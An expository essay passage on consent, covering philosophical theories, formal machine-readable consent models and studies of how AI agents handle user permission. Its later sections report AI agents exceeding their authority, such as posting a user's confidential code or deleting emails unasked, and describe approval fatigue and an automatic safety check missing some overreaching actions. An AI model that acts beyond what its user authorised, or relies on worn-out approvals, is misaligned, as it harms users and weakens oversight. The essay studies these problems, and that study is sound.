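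*Graduated Consent in Contract* defends a related theory, which ranks consent on a single scale for both contracts and wrongs such as battery. Express agreement or refusal counts for most, while implied and hypothetical consent count for less. Suppose a woman in labour refuses an episiotomy, a cut to widen the vaginal opening, and the doctor makes the cut anyway because he thinks most women would agree to it. Her refusal outweighs his guess. By the same ranking, a roofer could not charge a homeowner for repairs she had turned down, however sensible they were.

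The middle view is informative only if the conditions for consent vary because of features found in more than one field. Several of the differences in the table fit this description. People owe each other more information when one of them knows much more than the other. They need better evidence of consent when a mistake would be serious and hard to correct. A person can bind herself more firmly about her property than about her body, whether the agreement is medical or commercial. Online tracking, for example, is a business matter, but European law lets people withdraw their consent to it because personal data is closer to the person than ordinary property is.

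This view explains the table best of the three. It also lets us argue about a new case by asking how much each side knows, how serious a mistake would be and whether the agreement concerns someone's body, without first deciding which field the case belongs to.

The misheard yes suggests that the reasons for caring about consent differ too, which this doesn't explain. But people can value one power for several reasons. They use money to buy food, to impress their neighbours and to feel safe, and we don't need a separate theory of money for each. Similarly, a woman who lets a shop deliver a parcel to her porch and a woman who agrees to have sex with her husband both release someone from a duty. The first may care only that the parcel arrives, and would be just as happy if the driver left it there by luck without seeing her instructions. The second would have good reason to be upset to learn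 that her husband hadn't been listening to her answer.

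## How can consent be written down so that a machine can reason with it?

Many websites record a visitor's consent when she accepts cookies, and other programs check that record before they track her. A program can tell from the record whether she accepted, but not whether her permission covers a new use of her data, whether she was free to refuse, or whether it should also ask someone else.

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, argued that computer scientists relied on consent without giving programs any way to represent it or reason about it. He thought notice and choice had spread because it is easy to implement. He was more interested in agents, which are programs that act on people's behalf. For example, if Alice uses an app that posts her pictures, her agent should make sure that any friends shown in them agree too. The app's designers can't determine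 in advance whose consent is needed, because that depends on who is in each picture.

Much of the work on machine ethics at the time concerned trolley problems, in which a machine has to choose which of two groups of people to kill. Singh thought these had little to offer, because whoever makes the choice knows exactly what will happen and faces the problem only once. They also have no time to ask anyone's permission, whereas Alice's agent can send her friends a message.

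### Nine criteria

Singh listed nine things that affect whether consent is valid. He grouped them by three standards that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied to communication. Roughly, these require that a statement is true, that the speaker has the right beliefs and intentions, and that making the statement is justified in the social setting.

| Standard | Criterion | What it requires |
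|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Visibility | The consent-giver communicates her consent |
| | Free will | Nobody coerces her |
| **Subjective** | Truth | Her relevant beliefs are true and complete |
| | Capacity | She is mentally fit to decide |
| | Cognition | She has the beliefs and intentions that go with consenting |
| | Attention | She actually thinks about it |
| **Practical** | Statutes | She meets legal conditions, such as a minimum age |
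| | Power | The consent-receiver does not subjugate her |
| | Honesty | The consent-receiver does not mislead her |

The list covers the usual three conditions for valid consent and adds that the consent-giver must communicate her consent and satisfy the law. Some of the criteria are too strict as written. Hardly anyone has complete beliefs, and a patient can consent to a blood test without knowing where the syringe came from. The attention criterion would invalidate most standard-form contracts.

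Some of the criteria would also be much easier for a program to check than others. It can detect that a woman has typed "yes", and it may be able to look up her age. Free will is in the same group as visibility, but a typed "yes" looks the same whether or not her husband is threatening to hit her. Singh offered the list as a starting point for research and did not try to turn it into a program.

### A consent with five parts

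Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, have gone furthest towards writing consent down in a form that a machine can reason with. In their model, every agent, whether a person or a program, has resources that belong to it, such as a car or a photograph. Agents are subject to *norms*, machine-readable rules that authorise or forbid an agent to do something, or commit it to doing so. Some norms forbid agents to use each other's resources. Consent lifts such a ban for a particular use, much as an invitation lifts a guest's duty to stay out of the house.

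Each consent is an ordered list of five items, which they call a consent instance:

⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩

Suppose a woman lends a friend her car for the weekend so he can move house, but tells him not to park it outside his old home because the street is dangerous. She is the consent-giver, *G*, and he is the consent-receiver, *R*. *N* is the set of norms they agree on. His stated goal, *g*, is to move his belongings, and the action that needs her consent, *t*, is driving the car.

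An action is itself a pair, ⟨p, r⟩, where *r* is the resource and *p* is what becomes true once someone has done the action. Here *r* is the car and *p* is "he has driven the car".

The norms in *N* normally include at least two. The first is an *authorisation*:

⟨G, R, c, ⟨p, r⟩⟩, where c = *start* ∧ ¬*end*

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". So G authorises R to do the action as long as the starting condition holds and the expiry condition does not. For the car, the starting condition might be that Saturday has begun, and the expiry condition that Sunday has ended.

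The second norm is a *commitment*, ⟨R, G, p, g⟩. R commits to G that if *p* comes true, he will bring about his stated goal, *g*. Apeiron and colleagues include it to make the consent-receiver say what he wants the permission for, and they drop it when someone gives permission without being asked. This requirement is strange in the friend's case, because if he drives the car to his old home and then decides not to move, he has broken a commitment to the car's owner, who probably doesn't care whether he moves.

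The two can add other norms, such as the ban on parking in the dangerous street.

Four ideas from the philosophy of consent guided this design. The first is that consent requires an action, so the woman can't lend her car just by feeling generous. The second is that each consent is for a particular agent, action and goal, and changing any of these makes it a different consent. A shop with permission to recommend products based on a customer's browsing does not also have permission to work out that she is pregnant and recommend cots.

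The third requirement is that the consent-receiver must be able to do what he has permission to do. Apeiron and colleagues think that a man who lets a friend ride his motorcycle, knowing it is broken, violates this requirement. That seems too strict, because if the friend repairs the motorcycle, he doesn't need to ask again before riding it. The fourth is that consent lasts until someone does something to change it. If a parent lets her child drive her car and then goes to sleep, the child still has permission.

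### Seven states and four algorithms

At any time, a consent instance is in one of seven states:

| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| **Negotiating** | The two agents are discussing the norms, and none is in force yet |
| **Deferred** | They have failed to agree |
| **Active** | They have agreed, and the norms are in force |
| **Unrealised** | The permission has expired before the consent-receiver used it |
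| **Renegotiate** | One of them has withdrawn |
| **Honoured** | They have fulfilled all the norms, and R has achieved his stated goal |
| **Violated** | One of them has broken at least one norm |

Every state except Negotiating and Active is final. To start again, the agents have to create a new instance.

Four algorithms move a consent through these states:

1. *Finding whom to ask.* The program looks up who owns the resource. If the agent that wants to act is the owner, or already has the owner's authorisation, it needn't ask anybody. Otherwise it must ask the owner.
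2. *Asking.* The program creates an instance with no norms in it and marks it Negotiating. The agent states its goal and negotiates with the owner. If they agree, the program fills in the norms and marks the consent Active. If they don't, it marks the consent Deferred.
3. *Deciding whether to act.* The agent runs the first algorithm and, if it has to ask someone, the second. If the consent becomes Active, the program adds the agreed norms to the rules in force and the agent may go ahead.
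4. *Monitoring.* For each Active consent, the program asks whether the permission has expired unused, whether anyone has broken an agreed norm, whether they have fulfilled all of them, and whether anyone has withdrawn. It asks in that order, and the first "yes" decides the new state.

The definition of a consent instance puts the giver before the receiver, but the second and fourth algorithms put the receiver first. A programmer would have to use one order throughout, because a program that mixed them could record that the friend lent the car to the woman who owns it.

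### The photo that Facebook scanned

Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to a case from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm caused by AI systems. Facebook used to scan uploaded photos and suggest the names of the people in them. In doing so, it allegedly stored biometric data, such as face measurements, without consent, which the US state of Illinois forbids.

In the model, the user owns her photo and her account. Before she agrees to anything, the norms forbid Facebook to scan the photo, to store biometric data from it, or to delete the account. She then gives this consent, where U is the user and F is Facebook:

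⟨U, F, N, *suggest a tag*, ⟨*photo scanned*, photo⟩⟩

*N* contains two norms, an authorisation and a commitment. The authorisation lets Facebook scan the photo once the user has uploaded it, and expires if she deletes her account. Under the commitment, Facebook must suggest a tag if it scans the photo.

This consent lifts only the ban on scanning. Nothing in *N* mentions storing biometric data, so Facebook still isn't allowed to keep it. Facebook can't argue that a user who let it scan her face must also have agreed to let it keep the results. The model gets this right because it forbids everything the owner hasn't permitted, just as it is morally wrong to use her house in ways she hasn't permitted.

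If the story changes, the consent can enter other states. Suppose Facebook asks to scan the photo and collect biometric data, but the user agrees only to the scan. If Facebook accepts her condition, the consent is Active. If it insists on the data, the consent is Deferred and Facebook may not scan the photo either. If she deletes her account before the scan, the consent is Unrealised. If she changes her settings before the scan, the consent moves to Renegotiate. If Facebook scans the photo and suggests a tag without storing the data, it has honoured the consent.

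If Facebook scans the photo but suggests no tag, the consent is Violated. Most users would find this result odd, since someone whose photo was too blurred to tag would hardly feel that Facebook had wronged her.

A more serious problem is that the monitoring algorithm checks only the agreed norms in *N*, which don't include the ban on storing data. If Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and secretly keeps the biometric data, it has done everything the two agreed norms require, so the program could mark the consent Honoured even though Facebook has broken a background rule. The model lets the user fix this easily by adding the ban to the agreed norms. A program that checked both the agreed norms and the background rules would be safer, because it wouldn't rely on her to do so.

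The example may also fail the requirement that a permission be usable. To identify a face, a program has to compare it with other data, which may well be stored measurements of the same face. If so, the user has authorised a scan that can't achieve its stated goal. Someone who understood the software would have noticed this during the negotiation, but an ordinary user wouldn't.

### A surgery, a sexual encounter and a sale

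Apeiron and colleagues intend the model to work in any field, but their examples mostly concern photos, accounts and cars, so the model is worth trying on harder cases.

A man with a gangrenous foot agrees to let a surgeon amputate it. He is G, the surgeon is R, the resource is his body, the action is the amputation, and her goal is to save his life. The model represents the scope of his consent well, because under it she has no authorisation to also remove a mole from his back or to send a colleague to operate in her place.

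The model has no field, however, for capacity, understanding or pressure. The second algorithm requires only that the negotiation succeeded, so the consent becomes Active even if the man is delirious, believes that the surgeon is going to wash his foot, or agrees because she has threatened to withhold his painkillers. The model can therefore record his consent but can't determine whether it is valid.

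A programmer could add the missing conditions to the authorisation. One must be that the man had decision-making capacity when he agreed. If the authorisation applied only while he had capacity, it would lapse when the anaesthetic took effect, before the surgeon could operate.

The commitment also needs changing, because surgeons commit to taking proper care, not to succeeding. Under the model's definition, the surgeon violates the consent if she amputates and the man dies anyway, however skilful she was.

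The model also accepts the surgeon's stated goal without checking it. The third algorithm includes a separate step that lets an agent state a goal different from its real one, because people do this. Suppose a physician examines a man's testicles for sexual pleasure but tells him the examination is for cancer. If the physician does check for cancer, he achieves his stated goal, and the program marks the consent Honoured. The patient could have added a norm forbidding any other purpose, but a program still couldn't detect what the physician was thinking.

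A rule that consent continues during sleep suits a parent who has lent her child the car. She loses nothing by sleeping, and her child doesn't need to wake her to keep driving. But if a woman agrees to sex and then falls asleep, the same rule implies that her partner may have sex with her while she sleeps, a conclusion Canada's Supreme Court rejected in *R v J.A.* A programmer could add a condition that ends consent to sex when the person falls asleep, but if she forgot to, the program would treat the consent as still valid. A safer program would assume that consent to sex ends with sleep unless it has good reason to think otherwise.

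Changing one's mind during sex is harder to represent. The model treats an action only as a change in what is true, so it can represent the time before and after sex but not the time during it, when people mostly need to be able to stop. Since the monitoring algorithm checks for withdrawal last, it might count all the couple's norms as fulfilled as soon as they begin, mark the consent Honoured, and stop monitoring before the woman says "stop". For sex, a program should check for withdrawal first and keep checking.

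Apeiron and colleagues say they follow the hybrid account, but in practice the model follows the communicative account. The hybrid account also requires a particular state of mind in the person giving consent, and a consent instance has no place to record it. If a woman says yes out of politeness and hopes her date will decline, the consent still becomes Active.

Either agent in the model can withdraw consent at any time. If a woman agrees to sell her car and changes her mind before the day of the sale, her consent moves to Renegotiate and, in the model, she owes the buyer nothing, although a court would still hold her to the agreement. To represent a sale properly, a program would have to record her promise separately from her permission, so that the promise still held after she withdrew the permission.

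The model also has no action that transfers ownership. Suppose the sale goes through, and the buyer uses his program to check whether he may paint the car green. The first algorithm looks up the owner, finds the woman who sold it, and returns an instruction to ask her. Someone would have to add a step that moves the car from her list of resources to his.

The model therefore suits lending better than it suits surgery, sex or selling. Most of the repairs add to the same basic structure, which fits the idea that consent is one power with varying conditions. A program could use the same five items for a blood test and for a kiss if it had different rules for when each permission lapses and how quickly it must respond to a withdrawal. A sale needs more, because it involves a promise and a transfer of ownership as well as a permission.

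The model also assumes, for simplicity, that each resource has only one owner, so it has trouble with shared resources such as a photo of three friends.

### Has anyone tested it?

A master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, simulated agents that use the model to share resources. The agents had three different personas, and the thesis examined how varying their sensitivity to consent affected each persona and the whole system. It also investigated whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can absorb the model and reason with it. According to the abstract, they can, but it gives no indication of how well and no results from the simulations.

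Simulations like these might show, for example, whether agents waste a lot of time asking for permission. They can't show whether the model's verdicts match people's judgments about what counts as consent, since the simulated agents follow the model's rules by design. *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) describes a planned study that would test this by comparing the model's verdicts with what people expect to happen.

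Apeiron also describes a problem with passing on permission. A woman lets her agent send out invitations to her meetings and lets other agents forward them. One of those agents invites somebody she can't stand. She permitted forwarding, but it isn't clear that she gave up her right to decide who comes. The same problem arises between people, but a program could forward the invitation to a thousand people before she noticed.

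*Anumati* (2026) proposes a consent record for AI agents that communicate through two existing standards, A2A and MCP. Whenever an agent acts, it records which clause it consulted, what it decided and why. It can add entries but not change earlier ones. The paper describes the life cycle of consent in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely. A program checked that this description has seven safety properties (certain bad things never happen) and two liveness properties (certain good things eventually happen).

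Checks like these could catch some of the mistakes in the monitoring algorithm above, such as marking a consent Honoured while someone is storing data against the rules. They can't show that an agent's record is true, and *Anumati* lists its reliance on agents' own records among its limitations.

### Plans instead of property

Apeiron and colleagues' model decides whether an agent needs consent by looking for the owner of a resource. But people can wrong each other without touching anyone's property. A driver who forces her way in front of another car takes nothing the other driver owns, since neither owns the road.

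Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, start from people's plans instead. They propose three principles for machines. Under the *autonomy principle*, roughly, an agent should not interfere with other agents' ethical plans without those agents' informed or implied consent. The other two principles require that an agent's reasons still make sense if everyone acts on them, and that its action do at least as much good as any other action the first two principles allow.

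They derive the autonomy principle from the idea that reasons apply equally to everyone. If I interfere with your plans for certain reasons, I have to accept that you could interfere with mine for the same reasons. I would then be deciding to do something while also endorsing being stopped from doing it, which they regard as a contradiction. This doesn't quite follow. A tennis player tries to win and accepts that her opponent may try to stop her, and she isn't contradicting herself.

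They define a plan as reasons and an action, and write it as C ⇒ₐ A. This means that agent *a* takes the reasons C to justify doing A, not that A follows logically from C.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, use modal logic, the logic of what is possible and necessary, to say when two plans are consistent. Suppose agent *a* plans to do A₁ for reasons C₁, and agent *b* plans to do A₂ for reasons C₂. From *a*'s point of view, the plans are consistent when:

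◇ₐ P(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□ₐ P(C₁ ∧ C₂)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | "and", "or", "not" |
| P(S) | It is physically possible for S to be true |
| ◇ₐ S | Agent *a* can rationally believe S |
| □ₐ S | Rationality requires agent *a* to believe S |

The part before ∨ means that *a* can rationally believe that both actions could happen. The part after it means that *a* can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. Only one part has to be true. If the reasons can't apply together, the two agents will never act on both plans at once, so the plans can't conflict.

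For example, a man wants to catch a bus and plans to cross the road if no cars are coming. He starts to cross without noticing a car, and a woman pulls him back. Their actions can't both succeed, so the first part is false. But he planned to cross only if no cars were coming, and she acts because one is. Their reasons can't both apply, so the second part is true and she respects his autonomy. If he had seen the car and planned to dash across in front of it, their plans would have been inconsistent.

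### Pushing into traffic

The formula has no symbol for consent. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, explain in a footnote that giving informed consent amounts to adding the possibility of interference to the conditions of one's own plan. For example, a volunteer in a drug trial who knows that the drug may make him ill changes his plan from "go to work on Monday" to "go to work on Monday if the drug hasn't made me ill."

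Kim and colleagues illustrate implied consent with a driver who wants to join a busy road from a side street. In some countries, drivers think it wrong to push in without waiting for a gap. In others, drivers on the main road expect people to push in and make room for them. Kim and colleagues discuss the example in words, but it also fits the later formula.

Suppose driver *a* is waiting in the side street, and there is room for her only if driver *b* brakes. C₁ is "*a* is about to push in", and A₁ is "*a* pulls out without waiting". In a country where nobody pushes in, C₂ is "the road ahead of *b* is clear", and A₂ is "*b* drives past safely without braking". The two actions can't both happen, so the first part of the formula is false. The road can be clear while *a* is about to push in, so the second part is false too. If *a* pulls out, she violates *b*'s autonomy.

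In a country where everyone pushes in, *b* instead plans to drive past without braking if the road is clear *and nobody is about to push in*. His reasons now rule out hers, so the second part of the formula is true and she may go. Kim and colleagues say that drivers like *b* perhaps consent by getting behind the wheel, because they agree to follow the rules of the road, including unwritten ones.

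### What the machine has to observe

The ethical principle in this example is that the plans must be consistent unless *b* consents. A survey of drivers could not establish that principle, but what drivers in a particular country expect, and whether they make room, are facts that a machine has to learn by observation. Kim and colleagues call the filled-in formula a *test proposition*. The principle requires this proposition to be true for the action to be right, and observation shows whether it is.

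Kim and colleagues argue that a machine that simply copies people will copy their faults. They describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, and suggest that in a crowded New York street the same wheelchair might learn to push its way through. Inferring how people ought to behave purely from how they do behave is what they call the naturalistic fallacy, and they keep the two separate to avoid it.

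Their treatment of implied consent comes close to this mistake. Observing that drivers in a city usually push in and that others usually brake doesn't show that everyone who drives there has agreed to this. That conclusion also requires the principle that people consent to the customs of any activity they take part in, which is hard to accept in general. A nurse who can get to her night shift only by car hasn't had much chance to decline, much like David Hume's passenger who woke up at sea.

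In the traffic example, the custom may be acceptable even without the nurse's consent, because it keeps traffic moving and everyone takes turns pushing in. In that case, fairness justifies the custom, and a machine shouldn't record that she agreed to it.

### Is the autonomy principle too strict or too lax?

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, thinks it is both. To show that it is too strict, he imagines two guests at a party who each want the last slice of brie. One reaches the table first and eats it, which ruins the other's plan, but he has done nothing wrong.

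Kim and colleagues could reply that the second guest planned to eat the brie if nobody else got there first, just as *b* planned to drive on if nobody pushed in. That seems true of most party guests. But the reply depends heavily on how we describe a plan. A pickpocket could say that his victim planned to keep her wallet only if nobody stole it. She knows that thieves exist, and may even have insured the wallet. To reject his excuse, we have to say that she *expected* some risk of theft without *accepting* it, which is close to saying that she didn't consent. So the formula doesn't define consent for a machine, and is useful only once the machine knows which interference people have accepted.

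To show that the autonomy principle is too lax, McDonald imagines a self-driving car sold on the condition that its doors stay locked unless the driver is on her way to do whatever would benefit the most people. A buyer accepts, and later finds herself locked in. The principle seems to allow this because she agreed. McDonald thinks the agreement is wrong because it uses her future self merely as a means to other people's good.

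A simpler objection may be that she now wants to get out. Her present plan conflicts with the car's, and the formula has no rule for whether an earlier agreement takes priority. People generally keep the right to change their minds about where their bodies go, even if they can make binding agreements about their money. The model of Apeiron and colleagues handles this better because it lets the driver withdraw consent, so a car that followed it would have to open the doors.

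The principle also has trouble with risk. In another example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car is following closely. Kim and colleagues say that the first driver should brake, because the second car might not hit her, even if it probably will. Braking is surely right. But if a bare possibility is enough, a doctor could secretly give a patient a drug that makes nine people out of ten ill, since he might be the one who stays well. Their principle about doing the most good would usually forbid this, but the patient's main complaint would be that nobody asked him.

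Someone can violate a person's rights without interfering with her plans. A trespasser who reads in a woman's armchair while she is on holiday doesn't stop her from swimming, sunbathing or coming home on Sunday, so the autonomy principle doesn't rule out what he does. The model based on ownership does, because the house is hers and she hasn't authorised him to use it. But that model doesn't rule out a driver forcing her way into traffic. A delivery robot could run both tests by checking who owns a garden before it takes a short cut, and whether anyone is trying to get past before it stops on the pavement.

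## How should a machine find out whether someone consents?

Once a delivery robot has identified who owns a garden on its route, it still has to find out whether she minds it crossing. It can ask her unless she is unconscious or otherwise unable to answer. But it then has to interpret her answer, and if it asks about everything, she may stop listening to the questions.

### What a machine can observe

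A program can't observe what a person understands or how free she is to refuse. It has only her words, clicks, conduct and silences.

| What the program observes | What it suggests | What the program still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| She types "yes, book it" | She permits the booking they have just discussed | That she noticed the price, and that nobody is making her type |
| She clicks "accept" after two seconds | She wants to get rid of the box | Whether she understood any of it |
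| She holds her face up to a door camera | She wants the door to open | Whether she knows that the camera stores her face |
| She doesn't reply to a message | She agrees, or she is asleep, or she hasn't seen it | Almost everything |

People also have to infer whether someone consents, but they usually have more evidence. A bank clerk who sees an old man glance at his nephew before every answer can speak to the old man alone, while a banking app receives only his taps.

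A program can check a person's understanding by asking her to explain in her own words what she is agreeing to, as a surgeon does. To protect her freedom, it can make "no" as easy to press as "yes" and make sure she loses nothing by refusing. This removes pressure the program itself creates, but not pressure from other people, such as a relative. Capacity is harder to check. A program might notice that a man's typing has become confused, but it would have to monitor how he types, which he may not have agreed to. It would also insult many people by mistaking their tiredness for incapacity.

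Singh wanted programs to seek consent in a way that is "explicit yet not tedious". These aims conflict, because a program that checks everyone's understanding every time is tedious. Designers would like a program to recognise when it can safely skip asking.

### How well do language models judge consent?

Few studies have asked language models about consent itself. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested eight models on a story from Sommers's research. A customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the product to charity. In one version, the shop assistant lies about the points. In the other, the assistant says the product is a bicycle when it is a camera. The models answered in the roles of 202 invented people, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the customer had consented.

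| | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| **People's average rating** | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| **Models' average rating** | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Both people and models thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer but left more of his consent intact. Seven of the eight models followed this pattern. But in both versions, the models saw much less consent than people did. Arbel speculates that the companies' safety training makes models cautious about the subject, though the experiment couldn't test this.

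The models' low ratings may not be a mistake. If Dougherty is right, neither customer validly consented, and the models were closer to the truth than the people were. But a shop that used a model to predict whether its customers would feel they had agreed to something would be misled. The story also states exactly who lied and about what, whereas a machine dealing with a real customer would have to find that out.

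*Same violence, different answer* (2026) tests whether seven chat systems recognise coercive control, in which someone dominates a woman's life through threats, monitoring or isolation. The researchers asked each system to write a letter in which she gives in, then scored separately whether it wrote the letter and whether it named the situation as control. Separate scores make sense because a system could refuse out of general caution without noticing that anyone was threatening her.

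Most recent studies test only whether an AI agent knows what its user has authorised. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios. In each, the model had to choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. For example, a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in her downloads folder. Moving a small image to the bin is reasonable, since she can get it back for 30 days, but deleting it permanently is more doubtful.

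The models agreed with the majority of three computer-science students in 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. Each student agreed with the other two in 74% to 80% of cases.

Even these scores may overstate the models' ability. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that only looks for certain words and phrases. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the models did. But when Pochampally changed one important feature of a scenario, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule usually gave the same answer.

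The models also did worse when they had to act. Pochampally gave them some of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and every model stopped to ask less often than when it judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the students most often, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is uncertain, but the result suggests that we can't predict how often an agent will stop to ask from its judgments about whether it should.

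Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority and built 286 tasks from them. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply there from her account that includes her confidential code. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models, agents did something their users hadn't authorised.

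Letting the models reason for longer made no overall difference. The agents also overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a task (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so the problem would remain even if nobody attacked them.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Agents that ask may be more careful in other ways, so asking may not explain the difference. The simulated user also answered every question consistently and never tired of being asked.

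Agents can usually complete a task without exceeding their authority. In a similar test, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* that at least one run did so for 86% of tasks.

### When is it worth asking?

Suppose an agent could do something for a woman, and the probability that she consents is *p*. If she doesn't consent, acting does her harm *H*. Asking her imposes a burden *c*, which is mostly her time and annoyance.

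If the agent acts without asking, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it will act only with her consent, so the only cost is *c*. She gets the benefit of the act whenever she consents, whether or not the agent asked first, so the benefit makes no difference to the comparison. Asking is therefore better than acting unasked when:

*c* < (1 − *p*)*H*

Let *H* be 100 and *c* be 1. If *p* is 0.95, acting without asking has an expected harm of 5, so the agent should ask. If *p* is 0.995, the expected harm is only 0.5, so the agent should just act. The two options are equally good when *p* is 0.99.

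The agent can also do nothing. If the act would bring her a benefit *B*, asking is better than doing nothing only when *pB* is greater than *c*, so an agent that is almost certain she will say no shouldn't ask.

To use the formula, a designer has to decide what *p* measures. Suppose a woman tells her agent to clear her Friday afternoon, and the agent is 99.5% sure that she meant to include coffee with her sister. She has given permission, but the agent is unsure of its scope. Now suppose she has said nothing about her medical records, but the agent is 99.5% sure that she would let it send them to her new dentist. Her consent is only hypothetical, so on the communicative account the probability that she has actually consented is zero, however willing she would be.

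Philosophers also disagree about whether the formula is the right way to decide. Suppose the agent sends records to dentists on behalf of a thousand patients, each of whom has a 99.5% chance of being willing. Asking them all would impose a total burden of 1,000 units. Acting without asking would harm about five of them, by 500 units in total. If a lack of consent is only a harm to be weighed against other burdens, the agent should send the records without asking.

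If consent is a constraint, the agent has to ask, even though asking everyone gives a worse total outcome. If it doesn't ask, the five unwilling patients can complain that it did something only they could permit, when it could easily have asked. Sparing the other 995 people an unnecessary question doesn't answer that complaint.

Making *H* enormous would not build the constraint into the formula, because a high enough probability would still let the agent act without asking. With *H* at 100,000, it could do so whenever *p* was above 0.99999. If *H* were infinite, the agent could never act, even after she said yes, because there would always be a tiny chance that it had misunderstood her.

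A better way to express the constraint is to limit what counts as evidence. For certain acts, the agent could rely only on something the person has said or done to give permission. It could accept a small doubt about what she meant, as people do in conversation, but it couldn't replace her answer with a confident prediction. Under this rule, the agent could cancel the coffee but couldn't send the records.

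Zhang and colleagues come close to treating consent as a constraint. They imagine Emily, who asks her agent to *suggest* which emails she could delete. The agent instead deletes a few itself, all advertisements she didn't want. She has lost nothing of value, but they still count this as a breach because she never gave the agent permission to decide.

Pochampally's students were less strict than the models. When a user hadn't requested an action, the share of the students' votes in favour of taking it fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, while the models' willingness to act fell by at least 78 percentage points. Three students can't settle a moral question, but they may be right that whether an assistant needs a request depends on the action. Most people would be happy for an assistant to correct an obvious typing error in their calendar without asking, but much less happy for it to read their diary,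 however confidently it predicted that they wouldn't mind.

Even somewho thinks acting without consent is just one harm to weigh against the benefits has reason to be careful about relying on a high probability of consent. If an agent acts for one woman 200 times a day and is right about her consent 99.5% of the time, it will act without her consent about once a day.

### How too many questions spoil the answers

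Asking more often is not a reliable way to avoid mistakes about consent, because people stop paying attention to the requests. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer, used to ask by default for approval before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

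Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. And users rejected 39% of the *plans* that Claude presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task, and swapped a clearly dangerous command into one of the approval requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

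These are a company's figures about its own product. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. But this was just as true at the start of the session, so it doesn't explain why they got worse.

The formula for asking assumed that the woman would always answer truthfully. Suppose that she notices and refuses only a fraction *q* of the things she would object to. Asking then prevents less harm, and is better than acting unasked only when:

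*c* < *q*(1 − *p*)*H*

When *p* is 0.95, an attentive person's answer prevents an expected harm of 5. If *q* is 0.17, as it was for the testers early in a session, asking prevents 0.85. If *q* is 0.05, it prevents 0.25. Both are less than the burden of asking, which is 1. These numbers are only illustrations, because failing to spot a dangerous command isn't quite the same as failing to refuse something unwelcome. They also don't justify acting without asking, since the agent could leave a risky task alone or find a way to ask that gets her attention.

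Each extra question also makes the next answer less reliable, and the cost *c* doesn't include this effect. An agent that asks about fifty trivial things may get a careless yes when it asks about something important.

When a user carelessly approves a command, that can be worse than not answering, because it leaves a record that she agreed. If the command wipes her files, the company can cite that record in its defense. But Dougherty's principle about medical consent suggests that a company can't rely on people's agreement after wearing them out with questions, because it has put them in a bad position to decide.

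According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off the program's permission requests or told it to stop asking about a type of command. People who do this give much broader permission than they would have if the program had asked them less often.

### Asking less and asking better

In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of thirty experts. They expect agents that ask for consent to every decision to fail for the same reason as cookie banners, and suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path. The figures from Claude Code give this some support, since people seem to examine a plan more carefully than a single command. Similarly, a surgeon discusses the whole operation beforehand and doesn't ask about every stitch.

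Another remedy is for the machine to decide whether to ask based on how risky the action is. In its automatic mode, Claude Code reads files without asking. It also edits files within the project without asking, because the user can review the changes. A second model checks riskier actions and blocks any that seem dangerous and that the user hasn't authorised.

Anthropic tried this check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program, and the model might mistake this for consent to overwrite the project's shared history. So a system that uses risk to decide when to ask still has to judge what the user's consent covers.

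The machine also has to judge the risk. In Pochampally's scenarios, the models were much less willing to act when the user couldn't undo the result, but whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. That may matter a great deal to someone whose unfinished letter goes to her whole office. The scenarios covered only a few situations, but they suggest that designers shouldn't let the model decide by itself what is risky.

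A *standing permission* lets a user answer a question once. She might allow her agent to reorder washing powder whenever it runs out, if the bill is under £20. A narrow permission like this saves her attention for more important things, but people who are tired of questions tend to write broad ones. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for running commands, and Anthropic says that many of these rules permit almost anything. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores the broadest rules and keeps the narrow ones. Like Llewellyn's treatment of small print, this limits how much a person can give away without thinking.

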